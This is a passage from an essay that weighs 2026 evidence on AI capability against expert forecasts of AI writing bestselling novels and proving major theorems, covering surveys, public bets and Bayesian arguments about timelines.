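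| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI divided by the odds of choosing the human, so a ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI 74 percent of the time, not eight times as often as the human. The percentages for prompted excerpts follow from their odds ratios in the same way.

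Even so, the trained writers reversed their verdict in the second round. If the study had stopped after the first, it would have been reasonable evidence that models of that generation could not match good human writers even for a page. Selection does not explain the change, because each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt. But the second round also differed in using only GPT-4o and 30 of the 50 authors.

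It is less clear whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught one. An author's complete works contain a lot of information about how that author writes, a little like the French dictionary in the prompt. But models trained on more text did no better than models trained on less, which is easier to explain if GPT-4o could already write well and fine-tuning only removed its habits as an assistant. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, which also fits that explanation. Clichés were part of the difference, but they accounted for only about 16 percent of the link between how detectable an excerpt was and how much the trained writers disliked it.

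General readers already preferred the prompted AI excerpts for quality, although they hardly agreed about which excerpts were better. A study that used only general readers would have found AI ahead with prompting alone. Because the instructions told both humans and models what each passage should contain, the results concern prose and don't show whether a model can plan a book.

### Discoveries without expert prompts

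Several companies have announced discoveries made with prompts that contained no specialist knowledge. Anthropic said its prompt for the model Mythos Preview amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". Engineers there with no formal security training left the model running overnight, and by morning it had produced a complete, working attack. Google DeepMind wrote that its system AlphaEvolve could work on large classes of problems without much expert supervision for each one. Hiverge, whose system set a speed record for training an image classifier, said that breakthroughs no longer required expertise in the field.

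These accounts may describe the prompt accurately but leave out much of the human expertise involved. Hiverge's system competed in an established public contest with a fixed dataset, fixed hardware and a target accuracy, so other people had already decided what counted as progress and how to measure it. AlphaEvolve needs a program that scores each candidate answer, and writing a good scoring program may require someone who understands the problem. Specialists may also have helped choose the model's training material.

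Checking a result also takes expertise, but how much varies widely. Running an attack on a program shows whether it works, and anyone who knows school algebra can confirm the Jacobian counterexample. But oncologists had to choose which of the co-scientist's drugs to test, and laboratories had to test them. A result from a beginner's prompt is most impressive when the beginner could also have recognised that it was right.

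The best evidence comes from tests in which nobody could help the model while it worked. First Proof's second batch and Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős conjectures were both tests of this kind, and AI systems solved problems in each. So for at least some research-level problems, AI systems can get from a well-posed question to a proof without expert prompting. But mathematicians posed all of these questions, and AI systems' ability to choose what to work on without experts is mostly untested.

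A fairly simple, direct test would have experts and beginners each choose ten problems in a field and write prompts for them, with the same model, budget and number of attempts. Other specialists would then judge the answers without knowing who wrote the prompts. If the experts' problems led to more interesting results, the difference would measure how much problem choice and prompting contribute.

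### What an outsider needs to know

Academic papers often leave out basic facts about the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Of those with full text available, only 18.4 percent gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2 percent reported whether it was on. They estimate that just over half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although each paper had tested particular models in a particular way.

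The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap of roughly one generation. That figure depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments, so they do not know how many conclusions a newer model would overturn.

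VERSIO-AI is a proposed checklist of 13 items. Its core is the exact model version, the level of capability a paper claims to describe, and whether the model used reasoning. Reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers.

Two sentences of explanation would be enough for an exam score, but a reported discovery or novel needs more. Outsiders would need the full prompts, including any papers, examples and corrections that people supplied, and a description of the tools and scaffold. They would also need to know which problems the same team failed to solve, how many attempts it made at each problem and what those attempts cost. If a person chose the published result, outsiders would need to know how many candidates that person read and what they knew about the subject. The model's original output should appear beside the edited version, as it does in Salim's paper on convex analysis.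 For claims about the model itself rather than the whole system, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends repeating the test in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

Companies may have commercial reasons to keep their prompts and scaffolds secret, and novelists may not want to publish their outlines. Counts are easier to share because they don't reveal the method. A company can say how many problems it tried and how many attempts it made, and a novelist can say how many drafts they discarded.

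## Dated forecasts and bets on discoveries and novels

Someone who forecasts an event and its date cannot pick the best example afterwards, as a company or a novelist can when announcing a success. Since 2016, several surveys have asked AI researchers when AI will write a bestseller or prove publishable theorems. Two well-known commentators have also bet on whether AI will do similar tasks by the end of 2027.

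### An AI-written bestseller

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Twenty-seven of them estimated when it would be feasible for AI to write a work of fiction, long or short, "good enough to make it" onto The New York Times's bestseller list. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Their combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2049.

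*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a much earlier date, 2034, based on 35 answers to a 2019 survey. The new survey also used a harder milestone. Short stories no longer counted, the novel had to actually reach the list, and the achievement had to be public. A harder milestone should take longer, so the earlier date suggests that researchers had become more optimistic, perhaps because of recent progress in language processing.

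However, Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date as 2059, ten years later than the one first published. They used the same answers but combined them differently. Each researcher had given three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both papers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, and from there the methods differ:

- Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average reached 50 percent in 2049.
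- Zhang and colleagues described each curve by two numbers, its shape and its scale. They took the median of each number across all respondents and drew a single curve from the two medians. It reached 50 percent late in 2058, which they round to 2059.

A few optimists can raise an average a lot without moving the median. In 2016, twelve of the researchers estimated the chance of an AI bestseller within ten years, and their median was 1 percent but their mean was 19 percent. The averaged curve therefore rises sooner, reaching 25 percent in 2030, while the other curve reaches it in 2043. With the 2019 answers, the two methods agree to within a year, so the forecast dropped between the surveys by 25 years under one method and 15 under the other. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists another date for the 2016 survey, 2046, which matches the median answer of 30 years from the 15 researchers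 who gave years instead of probabilities.

All these dates come from a few people who disagreed widely. In 2019, the 17 researchers who gave years put an even chance of a bestseller anywhere from 3 to 1,000 years away. Only one person answered the question in both surveys, and that person's estimate rose from 50 years to 70. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change for this milestone at the 5 percent level.

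The research group AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, with the original wording. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* gives a date of around 2038 from the 2022 survey and around 2030 from the 2023 survey. AI Impacts also gives about 2030 and reports that the expected wait fell by more than half in a year. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports around 250 estimates for each task, which makes the 2023 figure more reliable than the earlier ones. That figure was calculated with the averaging method, so the fair comparison is with 2049, not 2059.

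### Mathematical milestones

The surveys also asked when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America. They asked, too, when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and think of the theorems itself. In 2023 the organisers added a harder milestone, which required an AI system to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input.

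The table gives the year by which researchers expected an even chance of success.

| Milestone | 2016, as first published | 2016, recalculated | 2019 | 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | 2049 | 2059 | 2034 | About 2030 | Unresolved |
| Putnam | 2050 | 2060 | 2031 | By 2033 | Almost certainly met |
| Publishable theorems | 2059 | 2056 | 2044 | 2045 | Partly met |
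| Long-standing problem | — | — | — | 2050 | Met |

The forecast for long-standing problems was much too slow. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. The unit distance result of May 2026 arguably counts too, since Erdős posed the question in 1946 and the model needed only the problem statement. One early success would not refute the forecast, because an even chance over 27 years implies a 7 percent chance in the first three if the chance is the same every year. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and several early successes in one year are much harder to explain by luck.

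The Putnam forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. AI systems that can answer nine of First Proof's ten unpublished research questions should be able to solve Putnam problems, which have known solutions and which contestants solve in hours.

The milestone on publishable theorems is harder to judge because it has several conditions. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, so a model has proved at least one theorem of the required quality. Whether AI does so routinely depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra settled only two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures in its main run, though companies have spent far more on single problems. AI systems have worked mostly on questions people had already posed, so there is little evidence yet about whether they can think of important theorems themselves.

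### Were the researchers always too slow?

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey. The expected dates moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for only three, the bestseller and the two older mathematical milestones. Some of the delays are an artefact of the survey, which kept every old task even if AI could already do it. Respondents in 2023 could not give a date before 2023, even for a task that the 2016 group had expected by 2019.

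The first few years of results also suggest that experts do not always underestimate AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2016 answers implied that AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, and it had reached two. Some individual forecasts were too late and others too early. AI outplayed professional testers on a set of Atari games in 2020, about 13 years ahead of the recalculated forecast, and beat top poker players two years early. But it still could not beat the best human players at Angry Birds, though researchers had expected it to do so by 2020.

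These surveys also asked about human-level AI, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers seem to have little to do with the forecasts for the milestones. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave human-level AI an even chance moved only from 2061 to 2060, while the date for a bestseller moved about eleven years earlier. In 2023, the date for human-level AI dropped to 2047. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how soon researchers expected milestones such as a bestseller or a publishable theorem and how soon they expected human-level AI, though the samples were small.

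The wording of a survey question can change a forecast by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The combined date was 2047 when the question was about automating every task and 2116 when it was about automating every job, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents, which makes it harder to mistake a combined date for a consensus.

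### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members every month. They include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The monthly surveys allow the institute to compare predictions with what happens soon afterwards.

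LEAP's 339 experts gave an average probability of 23 percent to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This was more optimistic than the 2023 survey's even chance by 2050, but the milestone was easier because AI could succeed with human help. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution still came 14 years before the 2040 deadline.

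The "rapid" scenario will be harder to judge, because it combines two abilities that models may not gain at the same time. Models have moved quickly towards it in mathematical research, but no one has shown that a model can write a novel of the quality the scenario describes. If that is still the case in 2030, panel members could reasonably disagree about whether the scenario came true.

LEAP's experts were also too cautious about programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing, matching the forecast for 2030.

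A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test behind this result had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three. The gain in what AI models could do collectively was therefore smaller than the gain in the best single score. But the institute had also found, in a separate paper from September 2025, that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, including QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text.

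A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel came much closer, expecting a score of at least 60 percent on the programming problems by 2030. The institute plans to find out who was most accurate on questions like this and see what they predict about other subjects. Those predictions could be more useful than the median if the same people are right repeatedly.

### The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

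On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

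At these odds of ten to one, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above about 91 percent (20,000 / 22,000). The odds are weaker evidence of Marcus's view, since he would accept them even if he thought success fairly likely. Both men also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so if Brundage loses, he gives up the choice of charity, not an extra $20,000. This makes the bet a somewhat weaker sign of his confidence than the odds suggest.

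The tasks come from lists that Marcus had published earlier, without those that require a robot.

| Task | Conditions that could decide it |
|---|---|
| Follow a film it has not seen | Know when to laugh; summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Go beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Match The New York Times in length and quality; invent nothing |
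| Learn almost any new video game | Take minutes or hours; solve original puzzles in it |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Invent no cases |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code | No bugs; joining existing libraries does not count |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Fiction and non-fiction; little or no human involvement |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Little or no human involvement |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Shift a paradigm; little or no human involvement |
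| Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Succeed on all 20 test papers, from different fields |

A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide. Ten unrelated systems would not count, though some adaptation to each task is allowed. The judges may accept that AI can do a task that nobody has bothered to try, if doing it would be affordable. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

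Brundage can lose at most two tasks and still win the bet. He must therefore win at least one of the three that require work at the level of the world's best (the books, screenplays and discoveries). If he wins only one of those, he must also win all seven of the others.

By December 2026 the discoveries looked the most likely of the three. The unit distance model produced its disproof from the problem alone, which meets a strict reading of "little or no human involvement". Whether the result shifted a paradigm is less clear, because Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are much more famous problems, but cost might be an obstacle. Running ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours would stay within $1 million only if each agent cost less than about $1.14 an hour. Prices may fall enough by the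 end of 2027. The judges would also have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery of Nobel calibre, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Laboratory results such as KIRA6 are in fields that have a Nobel Prize, but they are far too modest.

The evidence about books is less favourable to Brundage. Wan and Chen's scaffold wrote novels of 100,000 words with almost no human involvement, but no human readers judged their quality. Experienced readers gave Orélien's novel a prize, but nobody has established how much of it a model wrote. Brundage needs a book that a model wrote with almost no human involvement and that readers judge to be good, as well as a work of non-fiction.

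Models have already done things close to two of the other tasks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came with a formal proof in Lean, which suggests that translating proofs into formal language is within reach. But the task requires getting all 20 papers right, and a system that succeeded on 95 percent of papers would do that only about a third of the time. Marcus and Brundage had already made this task easier after Daniel Litt raised concerns, limiting it to proofs that rely mainly on mathematics already in formal libraries. As for novels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found almost every planted contradiction in long stories, though spotting a contradiction is easier than explaining why a character lied.

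Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. One reader of their post objected that few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so these tasks test for more than ordinary human intelligence. The objection seems right, and it means that a win for Marcus would be weaker evidence about timelines than a win for Brundage. Brundage wins only if AI passes a very high bar, but Marcus could win because AI fell short on the books and screenplays, even if it could do most people's jobs.

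### How wording decides the outcome

Researchers in 2023 expected AI to be able to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could solve a problem like those on the Millennium list. AI has solved two Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, while the bestseller milestone is still unresolved. Long fiction may be harder for AI than researchers thought. Success in mathematics may also be easier to establish, since someone has to judge whether a book is "good enough to make it" even if it never had a publisher, a famous author or an advertising budget.

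An optimist could already claim success under that wording. Coral Hart says one of her novels, largely drafted by models, reached Amazon's top 100. A sceptic could reply that Amazon's list is not The New York Times's, and that Hart planned the story herself. Both readings are fair because the question does not say how much human help is allowed.

The 2019 wording avoids arguments about quality by requiring the novel to reach the list. But it also requires AI's role to be publicly known, and authors have good reason to hide their use of AI. A largely AI-written novel could be on the list today without the public knowing. Orélien's novel had sold tens of thousands of copies before his publisher concluded, from its files, that AI had played any part.

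The phrase "little or no human involvement" is similarly hard to apply to discoveries, because judges could call a result autonomous if they count only the prompt but not if they count the whole process. LEAP's question about Millennium problems was easier to settle because it required only substantial help from AI.

A forecast about novels could be nearly as clear if the forecasters fixed these details in advance, so that they knew what result would prove them wrong. They could limit the prompt to one page, forbid human editing, allow a single draft and have judges compare the model's novel with recently published ones without knowing which is which. The organisers of First Proof already use blind grading for mathematics.

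## Arguments from these cases to shorter or longer timelines

Two people can accept every result described so far and still disagree about timelines. They may have started from different forecasts, or they may disagree about how likely these results would be if general AI were still far off.

### How much an event should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that AI able to do all the work of a human researcher will arrive early, say before 2030. A model then proves a famous conjecture. To update the forecast with Bayes' rule, the forecaster needs two more numbers: how probable such a proof was if arrival is early, and how probable it was if arrival is late. With 0.9 for early and 0.6 for late, the chance of an early arrival becomes

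(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 0.225 ÷ 0.675 = 33%

A second forecaster also starts at 25 percent but thinks that enough computing power and an easy way to check proofs would probably have produced the result in either case. This forecaster gives the result a probability of 0.9 in one case and 0.85 in the other, and so ends at only 26 percent. Both forecasters have the facts and the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether proving a famous conjecture takes general ability.

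A third forecaster had given models only a 0.2 probability of proving such a thing if general AI was far off. The same proof raises this forecaster's probability of an early arrival from 25 to 60 percent. Sceptics who made bold predictions should therefore change their minds the most when those predictions fail.

The rule also applies when an expected event does not happen. If models had not proved a famous conjecture by the expected date, the first forecaster's estimate would have dropped from 25 to 8 percent and the second's to 18 percent.

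Several successes can be little more evidence than one. Five independent results, each with the first forecaster's numbers, would raise a probability of 25 percent to 72 percent. But if a single improvement in training made all five possible, the last four were likely once the first had happened, however far off general AI was, so they should add little.

### Four arguments for longer timelines

Dwarkesh Patel argued from an absence of discoveries when he asked why models that knew so much had made none. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprints the version he put to a scientist. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice that two different things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure. The blogger who reprinted the question had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them,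 and was less sure by February 2025.

A few months later Patel emphasised that models do not learn from experience on the job. New Savanna (2025) quotes him as saying that Claude 4 Opus could rewrite podcast transcripts but could not learn his preferences over time, so he still hired a person. He expected less than half of white-collar employment to disappear if progress stopped that day.

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted more broadly that none of the known ways of improving language models would lead to general AI. Ruthenis expected that rewarding models for correct answers would make them reliable at fixed kinds of task, but that this would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis thought models could solve only problems whose solutions were in their training data, and problems close to those. A model could therefore do one task and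 fail at another that any person would find equally easy.

Ruthenis also thought that users did much of the work they credited to the models, by choosing the sensible reading of a vague answer and the promising direction to follow. Ruthenis expected reports of AI innovation to turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, and estimated that in one such report the scientists had done about 90 percent of the work by choosing a problem they already knew had an easy solution. General AI, Ruthenis thought, would need a different approach, which somebody would probably find in the 2030s. But Ruthenis added that if "math is solved", the consequences were hard to estimate and the other predictions might fail.

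When a reader asked what would change this view, Ruthenis pointed to a list of observations. The reader objected that a model able to do those things would practically be general AI already. Another reader defended the list, arguing that people have often thought a task, such as playing chess, required general intelligence until a narrow program did it. That reader accepted that nobody may be able to tell that general AI is close until it is about to arrive. A forecaster who counts only such late signs as evidence will hardly update until then.

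Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has written at length about when general AI might arrive, asked for signs of deep understanding. A model that had it would find new instances of an idea, reshape the idea to fit new constraints and work out what new evidence implied. A single clever analogy would not be enough. A new mathematical definition would not be enough either, because a short script could generate some new and useful ones by combining known properties at random. Being the first to think of a standard notion of curvature would be much more impressive.

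Benson-Tilsen proposed training a model on text with every trace of angular momentum removed, then giving it some examples and testing whether it could reason about the concept. When someone else expected near-future models to pass, Benson-Tilsen agreed that they might, and decided that the test was badly specified because it was unclear how much else to delete. Physicists had worked on angular momentum long before anyone wrote down the cross product, the operation that now defines it. A better sign would be a model that roughly matched a human scientist in how often it produced new concepts and how good they were.

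Others in the discussion doubted that this ability mattered so much. One argued that creativity mostly consists of combining existing concepts. Another pointed out that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so an AI that used existing ones skilfully could still become very capable. Benson-Tilsen replied that models did not use existing concepts skilfully either.

The argument from fiction comes from an engineering student in China, whose essay *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse* treats the long novel as a stress test for language models. One of its main concerns is nested mental states. In a good novel, a character may misread a friend's motive because of a weakness he cannot admit to himself, while the friend does not realise this. The writer must keep track of what each believes about the other, and of how much the reader knows. If the narrator is unreliable, the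 writer must also track both what happened and what the narrator believes happened.

The student thinks models often mix up these versions and reveal a secret halfway through a passage meant to build suspense. Minor characters seem to exist only when the hero needs them. The student also sees no sign of narrative intent, such as a decision to slow down after a tense chapter or bring several threads together in one scene. Larger models might improve the prose and the consistency of the setting, but the student suggests that nested mental states and intent may need a different design.

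The student's essay is weak evidence about capability because it relies mostly on personal reading and describes what models do in "ordinary generation", without much scaffolding. The student accepts that a stored record of each character might help, and that experiments on how well models track people's beliefs have given mixed results.

### What the results of 2026 changed

| Source | Premise | Position in December 2026 |
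|---|---|---|
| Patel | Models have made no discoveries | False |
| Patel | Models do not notice valuable connections unprompted | Mostly untested |
| Ruthenis | Longer reasoning will not solve mathematics | Wrong about many famous problems |
| Ruthenis | Reports of autonomous innovation will prove misleading | Wrong in mathematics, still arguable in laboratory science |
| Ruthenis | Skill will not spread beyond work that is easy to check | Unsettled |
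| Benson-Tilsen | Models do not form new concepts as scientists do | Little evidence either way |
| Long-novel essay | Models cannot sustain nested mental states and intent through a novel | Untested on the best models |

The results on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem trigger Ruthenis's exception about as clearly as any result anyone could have named in early 2025. GPT-6 Astra failed on most of Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős conjectures, so many open problems are still beyond it. But a forecaster who shared Ruthenis's expectations should now be much less confident in the rest of those expectations.

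These cases weaken Benson-Tilsen's position less. Asked whether AI solutions to two Erdős problems had changed it, Benson-Tilsen answered "very little". Benson-Tilsen considered "doing mathematics research" too broad a category, because a model could prove something new without thinking of a concept that mathematicians wanted to use. The unit distance result partly fits that description, since the model relied on theory from the 1960s. But the model also applied a body of number theory to a question about points in a plane, which looks much like the rich analogies that Benson-Tilsen had asked for.

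Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to a heading in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to recent evidence about AI progress.

### From a lemma to the Riemann hypothesis

The argument for shorter timelines rests mainly on how quickly models have improved. In October 2025, GPT-5-Pro needed Salim to correct its mistakes and finish one step in the proof of a small lemma. By May 2026, a model had settled a well-known Erdős conjecture from the problem statement alone, and by November 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On this argument, if thirteen months were enough for that progress, models may not need decades to gain the abilities they still lack.

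Part of this rise came from higher spending, since the lemma took one conversation and Navier–Stokes took thousands of agents. The companies also publicised their best results, which can improve faster than typical ones. But spending and selection cannot account for all of the rise, because scores on First Proof's fixed sets of unpublished questions also rose while costs fell.

The speed also depends on how observers divide credit between people and models. The participant in Demski's thread who argued for sharing it said that mathematicians think of perhaps five rough ways to generalise a result, reject four, find that the last one fails too, and notice a useful trick along the way. A model that supplies the rough ideas while a person rejects the bad ones is already doing part of what people call having an insight.

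Suppose that a research project has ten stages, and models learn to do one more of them each year. Someone who counts only complete projects will see no progress for nine years and then a sudden breakthrough. Counting stages instead would show steady progress and make it possible to estimate when models will learn the tenth. But that estimate could be too early if the last stage they have to learn is much harder than the rest, as choosing which question to ask may be.

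Wyeth replied that it "would be pretty convincing" if people working with language models outcompeted people working alone and the method became mainstream. When Wyeth had tried models in research, they always seemed almost useful but never became so. By August 2026 few mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution, so Wyeth's test was not yet clearly met.

### Wyeth's bet and the AI Futures Project

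Wyeth moved towards shorter timelines before the most famous of these results. In 2025 Wyeth suspected that much of the apparent progress was illusory, and that this would become clear before models reached a time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. Wyeth then made a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In early 2026 METR's score for Claude Opus 4.6 settled the bet in Kokotajlo's favour. For a couple of months Wyeth had expected to lose, but the score was still a surprise, and Wyeth now thought very short timelines more likely than not.

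Wyeth said that measure was not the main reason for the change of view. Some months earlier, Wyeth had admitted to underestimating how far training models to reason at length could go, and had concluded that AI companies could reliably turn money into capability. At that point Wyeth still saw no convincing original insights from language models, and thought the earlier, more sceptical view might turn out to be right. In February 2025 that view had depended on the lack of discoveries, yet Wyeth gave it up while still believing that discoveries were mostly lacking.

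The AI Futures Project's own revisions in 2026 also had little to do with discoveries or novels.

| Date | Change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | METR's time horizons on software tasks |
| August | Slightly shorter timelines | Speed-up of programmers' work, and AI companies' revenue |
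| November | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress |

In these forecasts, an automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as he had previously assumed. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, at 80 percent reliability.

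The group also checked its published scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

By August the forecasters were less satisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

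The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the version of their model with the shortest timelines, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

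All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

Mowshowitz put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under half and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that many of the new forecasts were updates people should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace.

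These forecasters have good reason to prefer coding measures to theorems. METR can measure a time horizon for each new model, while proofs of famous conjectures come irregularly and depend on where companies spend their money. Coding is also closer to what the AI Futures Project is trying to predict, which is when AI will take over AI research. But programs are often easy to test, so coding measures, like mathematical results, leave open whether AI can do as well on work that is hard to check.

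### From work that is cheap to check to work that people must judge

Redwood Research's post on large software tasks explains most clearly why it helps when work is easy to check. Developers can use the checks to reward a model during training, and the model can use them while it works. It writes tests, tries a solution, sees what fails and tries again, so a poor decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project.

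The post divides tasks into three groups: those that a model can easily check, those that developers can check during training but the model cannot check as it works, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Its author, writing in spring 2026, thought that the drop in performance from the first group to the second was much larger than the drop from the second to the third. If so, most of models' advantage on tasks they can easily check comes from correcting mistakes as they work.

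The author's trials fit this account. On two software projects that would have taken people years, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, but where specialists had already made most of the obvious improvements, it made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week of work. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

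The author thought that taste and judgment were improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks, and that they did not transfer well from one field to another. The author nevertheless raised the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. Under Bayes' rule, an update of that size corresponds to evidence a little over twice as likely if automation comes by then as if it does not. So a person can doubt that skill spreads easily to work that depends on judgment and still shorten their timelines considerably.

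The unit distance result is some evidence that it does spread. OpenAI used a general-purpose model, with no program to reject false proofs as it worked, so the model had to choose which of its many ideas to pursue at length. But a mathematician can check each step of a proof against the previous ones, and a model largely can too, so the result shows good judgment in a field where mistakes are unusually easy to recognise.

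Long fiction includes work that is easy to check and work that requires judgment. A reader can easily check whether a bishop keeps the same name, and a scaffold that keeps records has reduced such contradictions, but deciding whether the bishop is worth reading about takes judgment. Falling error counts would therefore be weak evidence about whether models are getting better at work that requires judgment, even in a novel.

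### Why AI fiction might lag behind AI mathematics

If novels by AI really are weaker than its mathematics, there are at least three possible reasons, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Meaning for timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Models lack an ability, such as tracking nested mental states | Plots and characters stay weak even after heavy training and with good scaffolds | Longer, if other work needs the same ability |
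| Companies have made little effort | Fiction improves quickly once a leading company trains a model seriously on whole novels | Little change |
| Literary taste is hard to reward | Training pleases the people or programs that give the scores, but expert readers remain unimpressed | Longer for jobs that depend on taste |

For prose, the evidence is against a missing ability, since a modest amount of fine-tuning reversed trained writers' preference for human excerpts.

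Output length is a similar case. *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse* cites experiments in which many models struggled to write more than about 2,000 words, mainly because their training contained few long answers. GPT-5 later wrote stories several times that long on ConStory-Bench. The apparent limit of language models was at least partly due to a lack of suitable training examples.

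Companies also have a financial reason to concentrate on other work. According to Kokotajlo, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, nine months after its release. Nobody has reported comparable revenue from a model for novelists.

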